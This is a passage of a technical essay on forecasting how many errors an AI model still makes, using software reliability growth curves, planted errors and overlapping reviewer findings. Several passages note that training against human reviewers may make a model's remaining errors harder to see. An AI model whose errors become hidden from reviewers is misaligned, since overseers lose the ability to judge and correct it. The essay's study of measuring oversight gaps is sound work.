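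The Goel-Okumoto curve, fitted by maximum likelihood, gives a total of 86 errors, so about 1.2 are still to be found. A least-squares fit gives about 0.8 remaining. But after training on the third review, the model still makes 15.2 errors per thousand outputs.

Continuing the reviews makes the forecast worse.

| Reviews so far | Errors found | Forecast total | Forecast remaining | Actually remaining |
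|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 84.8 | 86 | 1.2 | 15.2 |
| 4 | 86.8 | 87 | 0.4 | 13.2 |
| 5 | 88.2 | 88 | 0.2 | 11.8 |

The forecast total rises by only one or two per cent a round, so it easily passes Wood's test of stability. In each round, reviewers find more errors than the curve predicted, and refitting the curve raises the total just enough to cover them. The forecast is off by a factor of about 13 after the third review and about 70 after the fifth.

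The curve fails here because easy errors disappear much faster than hard ones. Easy errors make up nearly all the early findings, so they determine b, and the fitted curve predicts that the remaining errors will disappear about as fast. Hard errors contribute only 2 findings to the first review, 1.8 to the second and 1.6 to the third, and this slow decline is barely visible beside the steep drop in easy errors.

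A logarithmic curve fitted to the same three reviews is wrong in the other direction. The table compares both forecasts with what reviewers would find if selective removal continued.

| | Errors found in the next review | In the next ten reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Goel-Okumoto forecast | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Actual findings | 2.0 | 10.1 |
| Logarithmic forecast | 4.9 | 25 |

The data alone can't determine which of these curves to use. Lyu notes that a single failure record isn't enough to distinguish between different explanations of why faults have different rates. In a paper included in Miller's *Statistical Modelling of Software Reliability* (1991), Miller and Ariela Sofer argue that no single formula is correct for reliability growth, and that a good fit to past data doesn't guarantee a good forecast. They require only that the failure rate falls, that it falls more and more slowly, and that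 its higher-order differences follow a similar pattern. They then calculate the highest and lowest continuations of the record that satisfy those conditions.

With three reviews, those limits are very wide. Reviewers could find no more errors or keep finding 4.2 per review indefinitely, so the next ten reviews might turn up anything from 0 to 42. The true figure of 10 and the forecasts from both fitted curves are within that range. The Goel-Okumoto forecast looks precise almost entirely because of its formula.

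More data would help in this example, because reviewers catch some of the hard errors. After the third round, the curve predicts 0.9 findings per 1,000 outputs, but reviewers would make 2.0. That difference would be undetectable in a review of 1,000 outputs. In a review of 10,000, reviewers would make about 20 findings against a forecast of 9, which is unlikely to be chance. A developer should record its forecast before each review and check whether findings repeatedly exceed it. If they do, this suggests that some errors are much harder to catch than others, and that a curve with unequal rates, such as Littlewood's, would be a better choice.

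### Errors that leave no trace

Suppose reviewers never catch the hard errors. They find 64 errors in the first review, 12.8 in the second and 2.56 in the third, each a fifth of the one before. The Goel-Okumoto curve fits these numbers exactly, with a = 80, and correctly forecasts that reviewers will find 0.64 more. But the model still makes 20.64 errors per thousand outputs, because the 20 hard errors remain. If it had started with 200 hard errors, it would make 200.64, and the reviewers' findings would be the same.

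No other curve would do better. The Pareto model allows for errors that are very hard to find, but it estimates their number from the shape of the later findings, which errors with a catch rate of zero don't affect. A longer record wouldn't help either, because the number of errors found would keep falling by four fifths each round.

Pai describes an extension called the enhanced model that makes the missing quantity explicit. Ignoring random variation, it can be written as

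m(t) = N × K × c(t)

where N is the number of faults present, K is the probability that testers detect a fault when a test reaches it, and c(t) is the share of possible fault locations that tests have reached so far. A record of findings can at best give the product N × K. In this example the product is 80, which could mean 80 errors that reviewers can all recognise, 100 of which they recognise 80%, or 280 of which they recognise 29%.

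### Does model training meet the assumptions?

Wood expected small departures from the growth model's assumptions to be indistinguishable from noise and large ones to require a different model. Training also departs from these assumptions, and good records make it possible to correct for only some of the departures.

- The curve assumes a fixed stock of faults. Retraining can add new errors at any time, as it does under substitution. Wood's two-stage method can handle one large change, but a developer that retrained after every review would have too few findings in each stage to fit a curve.
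- It assumes that programmers repair each fault at once and perfectly. Gokhale, Lyu and Trivedi call this impractical even for ordinary software. AI developers repair errors in batches, and some errors come back. If each round removes a constant share r of the errors caught, findings still follow the curve, but repeated findings raise its total by a factor of 1/r. With r = 0.9, the total is 11% too high. The developer can correct this if its log marks repeats.
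- All faults should be equally easy to find. Training doesn't meet this assumption, because errors differ both in how often they occur and in how often reviewers catch them. In the example of easy and hard errors, this alone was enough to ruin the forecast.
- Each remaining fault should stay as easy to find as it was at the start. Training against detection may break this assumption, and so may new reviewers or new guidelines.
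- Every unit of exposure should be equally likely to reveal a fault. A developer can come close to this with random samples and steady review conditions.
- Testing should resemble real use. Random samples of users' conversations meet this assumption reasonably well if people's habits don't change. Attempts to break the model don't meet it, and neither do most benchmarks. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* cautions that a test set may not represent the inputs a model will face after release.
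- Failures should be independent. For ordinary software this is often reasonable, and Lyu cites a study of 15 projects that found no significant correlation between failures. It is less safe for a chatbot, where one mistake can spoil the rest of a conversation. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues also point to older research in which the inputs that made a program fail lay close together, so a run of similar inputs could produce a run of failures. Counting one error per conversation reduces the problem, though it also discards information.
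- Testers should notice every failure. Wood's own list of assumptions leaves this out, presumably because it is hard to miss a crash. Wagner and Fischer do include it when they describe Musa's basic model, which has the same exponential form as Goel and Okumoto's. Human reviewers of AI outputs don't meet this assumption, and their findings can't show how far they fall short. To get from the fitted total to the number of errors the model makes, the developer needs an estimate of K from another source.

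## How well growth forecasts have done

The easiest test of a growth curve is whether it closely fits the findings used to draw it. A harder test is whether it predicts what the same testers will find next, and the hardest is whether it predicts the failures that people will meet in real use. Wood's forecasts for Tandem were put to the hardest test, but most published results come from the other two.

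A close fit is weak evidence that a forecast is right. Ullah, Morisio and Vetro' (2015), in *Selecting the Best Reliability Model to Predict Residual Defects*, fitted eight curves to defect reports for open-source programs. The table shows six of them for GNOME 2.0, a desktop environment for Linux. Twelve weeks after its release, users had reported 58 defects. R² measures how closely a curve fits the reports, and an exact match scores 1.

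| Curve | R² at week 12 | Forecast total |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic (S-shaped) | 0.994 | 59 |
| Gompertz (S-shaped) | 0.989 | 73 |
| S-shaped Goel-Okumoto | 0.974 | 68 |
| Goel-Okumoto | 0.981 | 926 |
| Musa-Okumoto logarithmic | 0.981 | 945 |
| Yamada exponential | 0.981 | 1,743 |

The logistic curve fitted best and forecast only one more defect. The published scores imply that users reported roughly 27 more by week 24, when the record ended, for a total of about 85. Three other curves fitted nearly as well and forecast more than 900. Those forecasts have no time limit, so 24 weeks of data can't refute them, but adding one more week of reports cut all three roughly in half.

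The US Army tested growth models on a military communications system. Massie (1990), in *Software Maturity Model Validation, Phase II*, used 85 failures from five machines that had run for a combined 355 days, or one failure every 4.2 days. Most of the models estimated an average of four to five days between failures, and Massie considered them reasonable because they agreed with the simple average. But the models had been given the same 85 failures, so their estimates were unlikely to differ much from that average. And if repairs were making the software more reliable, the current time between failures should have been clearly longer than the average for the whole test.

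The estimates of remaining errors were less reassuring. When Massie fitted one model by maximum likelihood, it estimated that 176 errors remained, with a 95% range of 168 to 183. Fitting the same model by least squares gave 257, which is outside that range. A version of this model that passed a standard test of fit estimated that only 176 errors were left, but it also forecast 2,261 errors in a further 71 days of running.

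### How to score a forecast

Most studies report the relative error:

relative error = (forecast − actual) ÷ actual

A forecast's measured accuracy depends heavily on whether it is scored on all faults or only on those still to be found. Suppose testers have found 90 faults and will find 10 more, but a curve forecasts 20 more. The forecast is 10% too high for the total and 100% too high for the remaining faults. A forecast of no more faults would be only 10% too low for the total. A developer who wants to know how many faults remain should therefore score forecasts on the remaining faults.

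A growth model can also give probabilities, such as a 30% chance that the next failure will come within a day. Let F(x) be the forecast probability that the next failure arrives within x hours. When the failure arrives, the forecaster records u, the value of F at the actual time. If the forecasts are right, the values of u will spread evenly between 0 and 1, with about 30% of them below 0.3. A *u-plot* is a calibration plot that compares the actual values with this even spread. Values bunched near 0 mean that failures keep arriving sooner than forecast, so the software is less reliable than the model predicts.

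A model whose forecasts are too optimistic early on and too pessimistic later can still have a good u-plot, because the two errors cancel out. Forecasters use a related graph, the *y-plot*, to check for this drift.

To compare two models, they can use the *prequential likelihood*. This multiplies together the probability densities that a model gave to the actual outcomes, each calculated before the outcome was known:

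PL = f₁(x₁) × f₂(x₂) × … × fₙ(xₙ)

For example, suppose model A forecasts an average of 10 hours between failures and model B forecasts 20, both with exponentially distributed gaps. The next three failures come after gaps of 15, 25 and 30 hours. Model A's values of u are 0.78, 0.92 and 0.95, which suggests that its forecast gaps are too short. Model B's are 0.53, 0.71 and 0.78. B's prequential likelihood is about four times A's, so these three failures favour B, but not conclusively.

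A forecaster can also use the u-plot to correct later forecasts. If failures that the model gave a 30% chance have happened 50% of the time, the forecaster can raise the model's next 30% forecast to 50%. *Comparing reliability predictions with reality*, a discussion on a system safety mailing list, quotes a researcher who worked on this method and was somewhat surprised that a model could learn from its past errors in this way.

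All these scores use only failures that someone noticed, so a forecasting model can be perfectly calibrated for the errors reviewers find and still be very inaccurate for the ones they miss.

### Forecasts of what testers will find next

Abdel-Ghaly, Chan and Littlewood (1986), in *Evaluation of competing software reliability predictions*, pointed out that different models can produce very different predictions for the same program. They recommended that users find the model that suits their own data rather than look for one that is best in general. Users still have to choose how to score the models, and Ullah and colleagues note that when the 1986 study compared ten models on five measures, the best model depended on the measure used.

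Keiller and Miller ran a larger comparison in 1991, using failure records from 20 programs. They cut off each record at 10% of its running time, fitted growth curves to that part, and forecast the number of failures in the rest. They repeated this at 20%, 30% and so on up to 90%. They tested six curves and eight rules for switching between them as data came in. Under some rules, they used the curve with the best fit. Under others, they used the one with the best past forecasts, judged by the u-plot, the y-plot or the prequential likelihood.

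The table shows the average relative error in forecasts of the failures still to come, ignoring whether each forecast was too high or too low.

| | After 10% of the record | After 50% | After 90% | Average of all nine points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 166% | 104% | 70% | 122% |
| Pareto | 103% | 72% | 60% | 80% |
| Goel-Okumoto | 103% | 59% | 47% | 71% |
| Musa-Okumoto logarithmic | 91% | 52% | 40% | 65% |
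| Best of the eight switching rules | 148% | 57% | 43% | 76% |

The logarithmic curve did best, but even with only a tenth of the record left, its forecasts were off by 40% on average. In one program, it forecast about two failures in that last tenth, and nine appeared. In two others, failures became more frequent near the end, and after 80% of the record the curve forecast only about half of the remaining failures.

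Keiller and Miller warn that this way of scoring favors models that forecast too few failures. A forecast can be too high by any percentage but can't be more than 100% too low, so a few large overestimates can dominate an average. They suggest that forecasting half the true number could count as equally bad as forecasting double. The Goel-Okumoto curve probably benefited from the scoring, since its forecasts were on average 41% too low after 90% of the record, which is about when a team would be deciding whether to stop testing.

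None of the switching rules did better than using the logarithmic or the Goel-Okumoto curve throughout. Keiller and Miller concluded that a company could use growth models to help plan maintenance for moderately reliable software, but not to promise that a program would run without failures. They also said that nobody had proved the statistical methods better than drawing a curve by eye.

### Choosing a curve for open-source and industrial projects

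Ullah and colleagues had more success with choosing between curves. They used 21 releases of seven open-source projects, including Apache and GNOME. For each release, they gave their method the first two thirds of the record and kept the last third to test the forecast. The method works as follows:

1. Fit eight growth curves to the weekly totals.
2. Reject any curve with an R² below 0.95, or with a forecast total below the number of defects already reported.
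3. Add the later weeks one at a time, and reject any curve whose forecast changes by more than 10% from one week to the next.
4. Of the curves that remain, choose the one with the highest forecast, because it is safer to expect too many defects than too few.

The method picked the most accurate curve for 17 of the 21 releases and the second most accurate for the other four. For 15 releases, the chosen curve's error was 3% or less.

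These errors are much smaller than Keiller and Miller's partly because they are errors in the total, which includes defects reported before the forecast. By week 16 of GNOME 2.0, when the method made its choice, users had reported 74 of the eventual 85 or so defects, so a forecast of no further defects would have been only 13% too low. The logarithmic curve's total was 19% too high because it forecast about 27 more defects and users reported only about 11.

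Choosing the curve well also can't help when every curve is wrong in the same direction. In the three releases with the largest errors, the chosen curves forecast totals that were 16%, 25% and 27% too low, and all eight curves were too low in each release. The similar forecasts could have convinced a developer that few defects were left, even though all eight were based on the same reports and none could predict that so many more would come.

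S-shaped curves did better than the others in 14 of the 21 releases, but they had done badly at Tandem. Ullah and colleagues think they did better here because users don't react to a new release straight away. Their records track weeks since release rather than how much people used the software, so slow uptake could produce an S-shape even if all the defects were equally easy to find. Tandem had logged computing hours, which largely avoids this problem. Likewise, a language model developer who counts reviewed outputs should have less need for S-shaped curves than one who counts weeks.

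Rana, Staron and colleagues (2014), in *Selecting software reliability growth models and improving their predictive accuracy*, studied large projects at Ericsson, Volvo Cars and Saab. The two most accurate curves, the logistic and the Gompertz, were both S-shaped. Rana and colleagues distinguish between forecasting how many defects will arrive and when, which a company needs to assign testers, and forecasting the final total, which it needs to decide on a release. They also found that forecasts improved when they used the growth rate of defect reports from earlier projects.

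### Borrowing data from other projects

Early in testing there are few findings to fit a curve to, so records from other projects could help. Kim, Ryu and Baik (2025), in *Deep Synthetic Cross-Project Approaches for Software Reliability Growth Modeling*, tested this idea on 60 records, using the first half of each to forecast the second. They compared two neural networks, one trained on similar records from other projects and the other on artificial records, with a baseline of whichever of six standard curves best fitted the first half.

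Each artificial record came from one of four growth formulas, with randomly chosen parameters and a little added noise. The table gives the median error in the running total of defects.

| Forecasting method | Median error |
|---|---|
| Best-fitting standard curve | 15.5% |
| Network trained on real projects | 12.6% |
| Network trained on artificial records | 11.9% |
| Network trained on both | 14.2% |

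The network trained on artificial records beat the standard curve on 38 of the 60 projects and lost on 21. Training on more artificial records didn't reliably help. The ranking also depends on how error is measured. When Kim and colleagues measured it as a number of defects instead of a percentage, the network trained on real projects did worse than the standard curves.

The network beat growth curves even though it was trained only on growth curves. This is probably because fitting a curve to half a record is unstable, as the GNOME forecasts were, while training on many complete curves helped the network avoid extreme answers. However, all four formulas assume that the total number of faults is finite and that repairs never add new ones, so the artificial records include no projects that break those assumptions.

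Real records have a related gap, since Kim and colleagues note that it is hard to determine how many defects were still undetected when data collection ended. Any forecasting method trained on such records learns when testers stopped finding defects, which may be well before none were left.

A developer of language models could base a forecast on its earlier models, for example by assuming that findings will fall about as fast per round as they did for the previous model. This is reasonable if the reviewers, tasks and training method are similar. But if training has made errors harder to notice, a fast decline in earlier findings would make the next forecast too optimistic as well.

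### Why rare faults are different

Most of the records in these studies contain dozens or hundreds of failures, so they mainly test forecasts of fairly common faults. Success in forecasting those doesn't carry over to rare faults.

Suppose a program has 1,000 faults like the rarest ones in the IBM products that Adams analysed in 1984, each of which causes a failure about once in 5,000 years of use. Ten years of combined running time on test machines would reveal about two of them, and nobody could infer the other 998 by fitting a curve to those two failures. A single customer would meet one of the faults only about once in five years, but 10,000 customers would together report around 2,000 failures a year. A forecast could therefore be good enough for any one customer but leave the company's support staff badly unprepared.

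If a chatbot makes a certain type of error in one of every million outputs, a review of 10,000 outputs has about a 1% chance of including one. If the chatbot produces ten million outputs a day, users will see the error about ten times a day.

Rare faults may also need a different curve. Keiller and Miller mention an observation that the failure rates of faults in some large operating systems follow a power law. The growth curve that matches this pattern did worst of the six they compared. A developer who chose a curve by its average success on ordinary programs would therefore have rejected the one that best describes some systems with many rare faults.

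Adams found that most of the benefit of repairing faults in advance comes from a fairly small number that often cause failures, and that these turn up early in a program's life. A developer can therefore reduce the error rate a great deal without knowing how many rare errors are left, though this doesn't help when a single error could be disastrous.

For systems where lives depend on the software, the main obstacle is the amount of testing. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in time t is e^(−λt). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below λ, testers need a period without failures of about

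t = 3 ÷ λ

To show that a program fails less than once in 10,000 hours, testers need to run it for 30,000 hours without a failure, which 30 machines can do in about six weeks. For a rate of less than once in a billion hours, they need three billion hours, or about 340,000 years on one machine. If the program fails and programmers fix it, it is a new program, and strictly speaking the testers have to start again.

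A growth model doesn't remove this limit. It may forecast that no failures are left, but Keiller and Miller point out that such models can't distinguish a program with no faults from one with a single fault. They conclude that growth models are useful only for moderate levels of reliability. The calculation also assumes that testers notice every failure. If reviewers catch a certain kind of error only 10% of the time, they need to check ten times as many outputs without finding it to reach the same conclusion.

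### When better searchers arrive

The studies so far mostly tested whether a record would continue in the same way. Security flaws provide a harder test, because the people looking for them and the tools they use keep changing. In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter (2006) studied OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long made security a priority. They collected 140 flaws reported between May 1998 and November 2005. Of these, 87 were already in version 2.3, the first release they studied.

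Reports of these 87 old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. (The published halves add up to 86.) People took more than two and a half years to report half of them. Ozment and Schechter tried seven growth models, and only the logarithmic one was acceptable in both its fit to the data and its forecasts of the next report. According to that model, the rate fell from about one report every 20 days to one every 42, and people had found 67.6% of the old flaws, which would leave about 42 flaws unfound.

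The percentage can be misleading because a logarithmic curve has no final total. If the rate had kept falling along the same curve, people would have reported roughly 85 more old flaws by May 2020, about twice as many as the percentage suggests.

In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues followed OpenBSD until 2020 and counted 263 flaws, 114 of which were found after the earlier study. Those 114 were found at a rate of about eight a year, down from nearly 20 a year before, so the decline continued, as the growth model had forecast. The 114 flaws don't directly test the forecast of 85, though, because they include flaws in code added after 1998.

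About a tenth of the 263 flaws had been in the code for more than 7.3 years before a patch appeared, despite years of review by a security-minded team. Nearly all of these must have been found after Ozment and Schechter's data ended, because neither study dates any flaw to before May 1998. Shi and colleagues dated each flaw by the most recent change to the faulty lines, so many may be even older.

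Reports of flaws didn't decline smoothly either. People found few between November 2011 and May 2013, and anyone who fitted a curve at the end of that period could reasonably have thought the flaws were running out. Three releases later, flaws per line of code rose slightly, with nine in new code and six newly detected in code from earlier releases.

There is some evidence that people became better at finding flaws. For buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error, the median time from release to patch was 1,073 days for those that entered OpenBSD before 2011 and 603 days for those that entered later. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because a flaw from 2015 could have been at most five years old when the study ended, so the later group leaves out any that took longer to find.

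The web browser Firefox had far more reported flaws, with 1,630 between 2011 and 2020. Half of them were in the code for more than 308 days, and a tenth for more than 4.2 years. Shi and colleagues estimate that Firefox had roughly ten times as many flaws per line as OpenBSD. They acknowledge that more people use Firefox and look for flaws in it, which may explain part of the difference.

The same problem arises within OpenBSD. Version 2.4 added about 420,000 lines of code, in which people had found 14 flaws by the end of 2005. Version 2.8 added about 400,000 lines, in which nobody had found any. Version 2.8's code may have been better, but Ozment and Schechter point out that version 2.4's additions included important security software, which probably attracted more attention. Vulnerability reports don't record how many people searched, how long they spent or how skilled they were, so a count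 of zero could mean that the code is clean or that nobody looked hard.

The way researchers count flaws can also hide a change in detection. When someone discovers a new class of flaw or a new way of finding flaws, several related reports often arrive together. Ozment and Schechter merged closely related flaws found within a few days of each other, because growth models need independent data points. This made sense for fitting a curve, but it also shrank the sudden jumps that a better detection method would cause. They also counted a bundle of fixes from an outside supplier as one flaw, which they acknowledge may make flaws seem to run out faster than they did.

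An earlier study by Eric Rescorla was less hopeful, finding no convincing decline in reported flaws for three of four operating systems (Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1 and FreeBSD 4.0). Ozment and Schechter argue that the database he used didn't reliably record when flaws had entered the code. The two studies also looked at different systems, so both results could be right.

In these records, the searchers changed gradually. The example of easy and hard errors shows what a sudden change could do. After the third round of training, the original reviewers would find about 2 of the model's 15.2 errors per thousand outputs. New reviewers who could catch 80% of both easy and hard errors would find about 12, six times as many, although the model hadn't changed.

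The comparison with OpenBSD may even be too favorable to AI developers, because training a model against human reviewers may make its remaining errors harder to see, whereas repairing one security flaw doesn't hide the others.

### When a forecast is worth using

Growth forecasts have been most useful when testers had already found dozens of faults, kept searching in much the same way, and wanted to know how many more they would find soon. Measuring exposure by the work done also helped. Forecasts were poor when the record was short, when reports increased again late in the record, or when someone used the curve to claim that almost no faults were left. The long OpenBSD record is a mixed case because reports declined for years, but old flaws kept turning up.

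Before relying on a curve, a developer can test it against their own past reviews. For each of several earlier reviews, the developer fits the curve using only what was known then and forecasts how many errors the next review will find. The developer can then compare the curve's accuracy with that of the simplest forecast, that the next review will find as many errors as the last. In the example of easy and hard errors, the curve forecasts 0.9 findings after the third round, the simple forecast is 4.2, and the true figure is 2.0. Both are off by a factor of about two, so the curve is no more accurate than the simple forecast, though it looks more precise.

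The developer should run this check on the number of errors still to come and score common and rare error types separately. It should also avoid fitting one curve across a major change in reviewers, tools or guidelines.

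## Estimating what reviewers miss from planted errors and overlapping findings

Reviewers' findings can at best give the total number of errors multiplied by the share that reviewers recognise. To get the total, a developer has to measure that share in some other way. Software engineers have had two methods for this since the early 1970s. They can plant known errors and count how many reviewers catch, or have two people review the same work separately and compare their findings.

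### Planting known errors

*Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) traces the idea of planting errors to a 1972 IBM report by Harlan Mills. He proposed adding artificial defects to a program before testing and counting how many the testers found alongside the real ones.

Suppose a developer plants P errors and reviewers catch p of them. They also find n of the N real errors. If they catch real errors as often as planted ones, then

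n/N = p/P

N = n ÷ (p/P)

If reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted errors, their catch rate is 80%. If they also find 120 real errors, the estimated total of real errors is 120 ÷ 0.8 = 150, so they have missed about 30.

The estimate is right only if planted errors are, on average, as easy to catch as the real ones. Reviewers must not be able to tell which errors are planted, and someone has to confirm the reviewers' findings so that false alarms don't count. The developer also has to keep planted errors out of the training data and away from users.

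Low catch rates are hard to measure. If reviewers catch 10 of 100 planted errors, the true rate could plausibly be from 5.5% to 17.4%, and the estimate of N is uncertain by the same factor of three. A developer would need to plant about 860 errors to measure a catch rate of 10% to within a fifth of its value, but only about 24 to measure a catch rate of 80% that closely.

### Comparing two reviewers' findings

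A year after Mills's work, S. L. Basin proposed using two testers and no planted defects. Biologists count animals in much the same way. They catch some, mark and release them, and later check what share of a new catch is marked.

Suppose Ana finds A of the N errors in a set of outputs, Ben finds B, and C errors are on both lists. If Ben is as likely to find the errors Ana found as the ones she missed, then

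C/A = B/N

N = AB/C

Ana's findings take the place of planted errors, with the advantage that they are real errors. The two reviewers don't have to be equally good. If there are 100 errors, and Ana catches 60% of them and Ben 30%, then Ana finds 60, Ben finds 30, and 18 are on both lists. The estimated total is 60 × 30 ÷ 18 = 100. Together they have found 72 different errors, so 28 are left.

Ana and Ben have to review the same outputs without conferring. Someone also has to decide which of their findings match. If that person counts two different mistakes in the same answer as a match, C is too high and the estimate is too low.

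The assumption most likely to fail is that Ben's chance of finding an error doesn't depend on whether Ana found it. An invented court case with an absurd name is easy for both to spot, and a slightly wrong dose may be hard for both.

### Both methods on the eighty easy errors and twenty hard ones

After three rounds of selective removal in the earlier example, 100,000 outputs contain 1,522 errors, 64 easy and 1,458 hard. Each reviewer still catches 80% of the easy errors and 10% of the hard ones, or about 197 errors in total (51 easy and 146 hard). About 56 errors are found by both reviewers in any pair.

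| Method | Estimated errors |
|---|---|
| Planting only easy errors | 246 |
| Planting errors that reviewers found before training | 253 |
| Planting four easy errors for every hard one, the mix before training | 298 |
| Overlap between two reviewers | 700 |
| True number | 1,522 |

Planting errors from the developer's own log gives almost the same estimate as planting only easy errors. The model really made the logged errors, but reviewers caught all of them, so 97% are easy. Even the model's original mix of errors is a poor choice after training has removed most of the easy ones.

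The overlap estimate is more accurate but still leaves out more than half of the errors. Easy errors make up only 4% of all errors but about three quarters of those both reviewers find. As a result, Ben catches 28% of the errors on Ana's list but only 13% of all errors.

The size of the bias depends on how the two reviewers' catch rates vary together. If d₁ and d₂ are Ana's and Ben's chances of catching a particular error, then on average

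AB/C ≈ N × (mean d₁ × mean d₂) ÷ (mean d₁ × mean d₂ + Cov(d₁, d₂))

When the same errors are hard for both reviewers to find, the covariance is positive and the estimate is too low. When each reviewer is good at finding the errors the other tends to miss, the covariance is negative and the estimate is too high.

If either reviewer catches every kind of error equally often, the covariance is zero and the estimate is right. Suppose Ben's replacement catches half of the easy errors and half of the hard ones. The replacement finds 761 errors, including about 98.5 of Ana's 197, so the estimate is 197 × 761 ÷ 98.5 = 1,522, which is the true total. A developer choosing a second reviewer should therefore care more about whether the reviewer catches every kind of error equally often than about how many errors the reviewer catches.

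Sorting errors by difficulty also removes the bias. Among easy errors, each reviewer finds 51.2 and they share 41, which gives an estimate of 64. Among hard errors, each finds 145.8 and they share 14.6, which gives 1,458. The two estimates add up to the true total. Sorting also works for planting, if the developer plants both kinds of error and divides the number of real errors found of each kind by the catch rate for planted errors of that kind.

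The sorted estimate is less precise, however, because it depends on about 15 shared hard errors. By chance, the reviewers might share as few as 8, which would put the estimate of hard errors at about 2,700, or as many as 21, which would put it at about 1,000. The developer also needs to sort errors by something other than who found them, such as whether a reader has to look up a source to notice them.

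None of this helps with errors that reviewers never catch. If the catch rate for hard errors were zero, the same 100,000 outputs would contain 2,064 errors. Each reviewer would find 51, with 41 of them found by both, and the overlap estimate of total errors would be 64.

### What planted errors have shown about reviewers

Medical journals have run some of the largest experiments with planted errors. In 1998, Fiona Godlee and colleagues sent *BMJ* reviewers a paper with eight planted weaknesses, and the reviewers noticed about two on average. Ten years later, Sara Schroter and colleagues planted nine major and five minor errors in each of three papers. *Keep calm and carry on* reports that between 418 and 522 reviewers examined each paper and found, on average, 2.6 to 3.0 of the major errors, or 29% to 33%.

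Schroter and colleagues also trained some of the reviewers, which had only a small effect. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four trials of training, mentoring and feedback, with 616 reviewers. Training had no effect on the quality of their reports, although the results varied a lot between trials and the margin of error was fairly wide. Report quality differs from the number of errors caught, but a developer shouldn't assume that a workshop will raise its reviewers' catch rate. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* describes the results of attempts to improve peer review as mixed.

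Reviewers in Schroter's experiment differed in ability. For the paper in which they found an average of 2.6 errors, the standard deviation was 1.9. If all reviewers had been equally good and had caught errors independently, the standard deviation would have been at most about 1.4. A developer should therefore plant errors in work checked by the same reviewers whose findings it wants to correct, because another group's catch rate could be quite different.

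Reviewers may also do worse on errors that nobody planted. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which peer reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a group of randomised trials. If those trials had 100 deficiencies and reviewers found 20, dividing by a 29% catch rate for planted errors would give an estimated total of only 69. The comparison is imperfect because missing details and faulty methods are different kinds of flaw.

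McAleese and colleagues paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug as if they had found it in a review. The programmers were also supposed to check that an AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three tries. Other reviewers from the group that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT then looked for problems. These reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, typically spent about fifty minutes on each example, and could run the code and consult manuals.

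Two AI critics, ChatGPT and a specially trained version called CriticGPT, caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than these reviewers did. McAleese and colleagues think this was mainly because the human reviewers wrote shorter reviews, but also because they didn't know some programming libraries well and some bugs were difficult.

In the more recent *EduPanel* study described earlier, experts caught large planted errors nearly twice as often as small ones. A developer that planted only large errors could therefore greatly underestimate how many errors are present.

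### The record of overlap estimates in software inspections

In a software inspection, several people separately read a design or program to look for defects. Engineers began using overlap estimates for inspections in 1992, but the early users didn't know how many defects their documents contained. They asked the inspectors, who thought the estimates seemed plausible.

Briand and colleagues made a better test with data from inspections at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. Software professionals had read requirements documents whose defects were known, including a 17-page description of a cash machine with 29 defects. The researchers formed every possible smaller team from the people who had read each document and compared each team's estimate with the known number. They tried four types of statistical model:

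- M0 treats all defects as equally easy to find and all inspectors as equally able.
- Mt allows inspectors to differ in ability.
- Mh allows defects to differ in difficulty.
- Mth allows both.

The estimates were usually too low. No method was accurate enough to rely on with two or three inspectors, and with three, even one of the better methods was typically off by more than 27%. With four or five inspectors, Mh models were typically off by 5% to 16%. Allowing for differences between inspectors barely improved the estimates, but NASA's inspectors were all experienced. It might help more for a developer whose reviewers range from students to specialists.

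The true underestimation was probably larger, because for two of the documents the known defects were those people found later in development, which left out any that nobody noticed.

Briand and colleagues recommend an Mh estimator called the *jackknife*. If k reviewers find S different errors between them, and f₁ of those are on only one reviewer's list, its simplest form is

N = S + f₁ × (k − 1) ÷ k

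The idea is that if many errors are on only one list, many others are probably on none. The statistician Anne Chao developed an alternative that also uses f₂, the number of errors on exactly two lists. One version is

N = S + (f₁² ÷ 2f₂) × (k − 1) ÷ k

In the example, four reviewers would find about 565 different errors, with 427 on one list and 81 on two. The simple jackknife gives 885 and Chao's formula gives 1,412, compared with a true total of 1,522. Chao's formula is closer, and in the NASA data Chao's estimators also tended to have the smallest typical errors. But their estimates were sometimes far too high, because a small change in f₂, the number of errors on exactly two lists, has a large effect when f₂ is small. When f₂ is zero, the formula gives no answer.

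Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues (2004), in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, found that most evaluations recommended the jackknife, but that more experience of using these methods in practice was still needed. *Investigation of the Effect of the Number of Inspectors* instead favours sample-coverage estimators, which it found need the fewest inspectors for an accurate result.

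Two reviewers may still be enough for a yes-or-no decision. El Emam and Laitenberger (2001), in *Evaluating capture-recapture models with two inspectors*, simulated code inspections and found that a model allowing for inspectors of different ability led to better decisions about whether to repeat an inspection than a policy of never repeating one. The model worked well when its assumptions held, but an AI developer's main worry is whether they would hold.

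### Correcting the bias with experience

Since overlap estimates are usually too low, engineers have tried to adjust them. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, sorted defects into groups and added a correction factor based on experience. One sorting rule separated defects that only one inspector had found from the rest. Those defects have no overlap, which is presumably why the method needs an outside correction. The correction improved the estimates in an experiment where people looked for spelling and grammar mistakes. Runeson and Wohlin (1998), in *An Experimental Evaluation of an Experience-Based Capture-Recapture Method in Software Code Inspections*, also got better results with an experience-based method on a program written in C.

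A simpler approach is to measure how far off past estimates were and adjust the next one by the same proportion. *A comprehensive evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating software defect content* (2000) identified theoretical limits to this approach and confirmed them with data.

Training against detection makes such a correction even less reliable, because it changes the mix of errors. Before training in the example, the overlap between two reviewers' findings gives an estimate of 85 errors per thousand outputs when there are 100, which is 15% too low. After three rounds of training, the estimate is 54% too low. A developer that corrected the later estimate for the earlier bias would raise it from 700 to about 825, still only a little over half the true number.

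### Reviewers who miss the same errors

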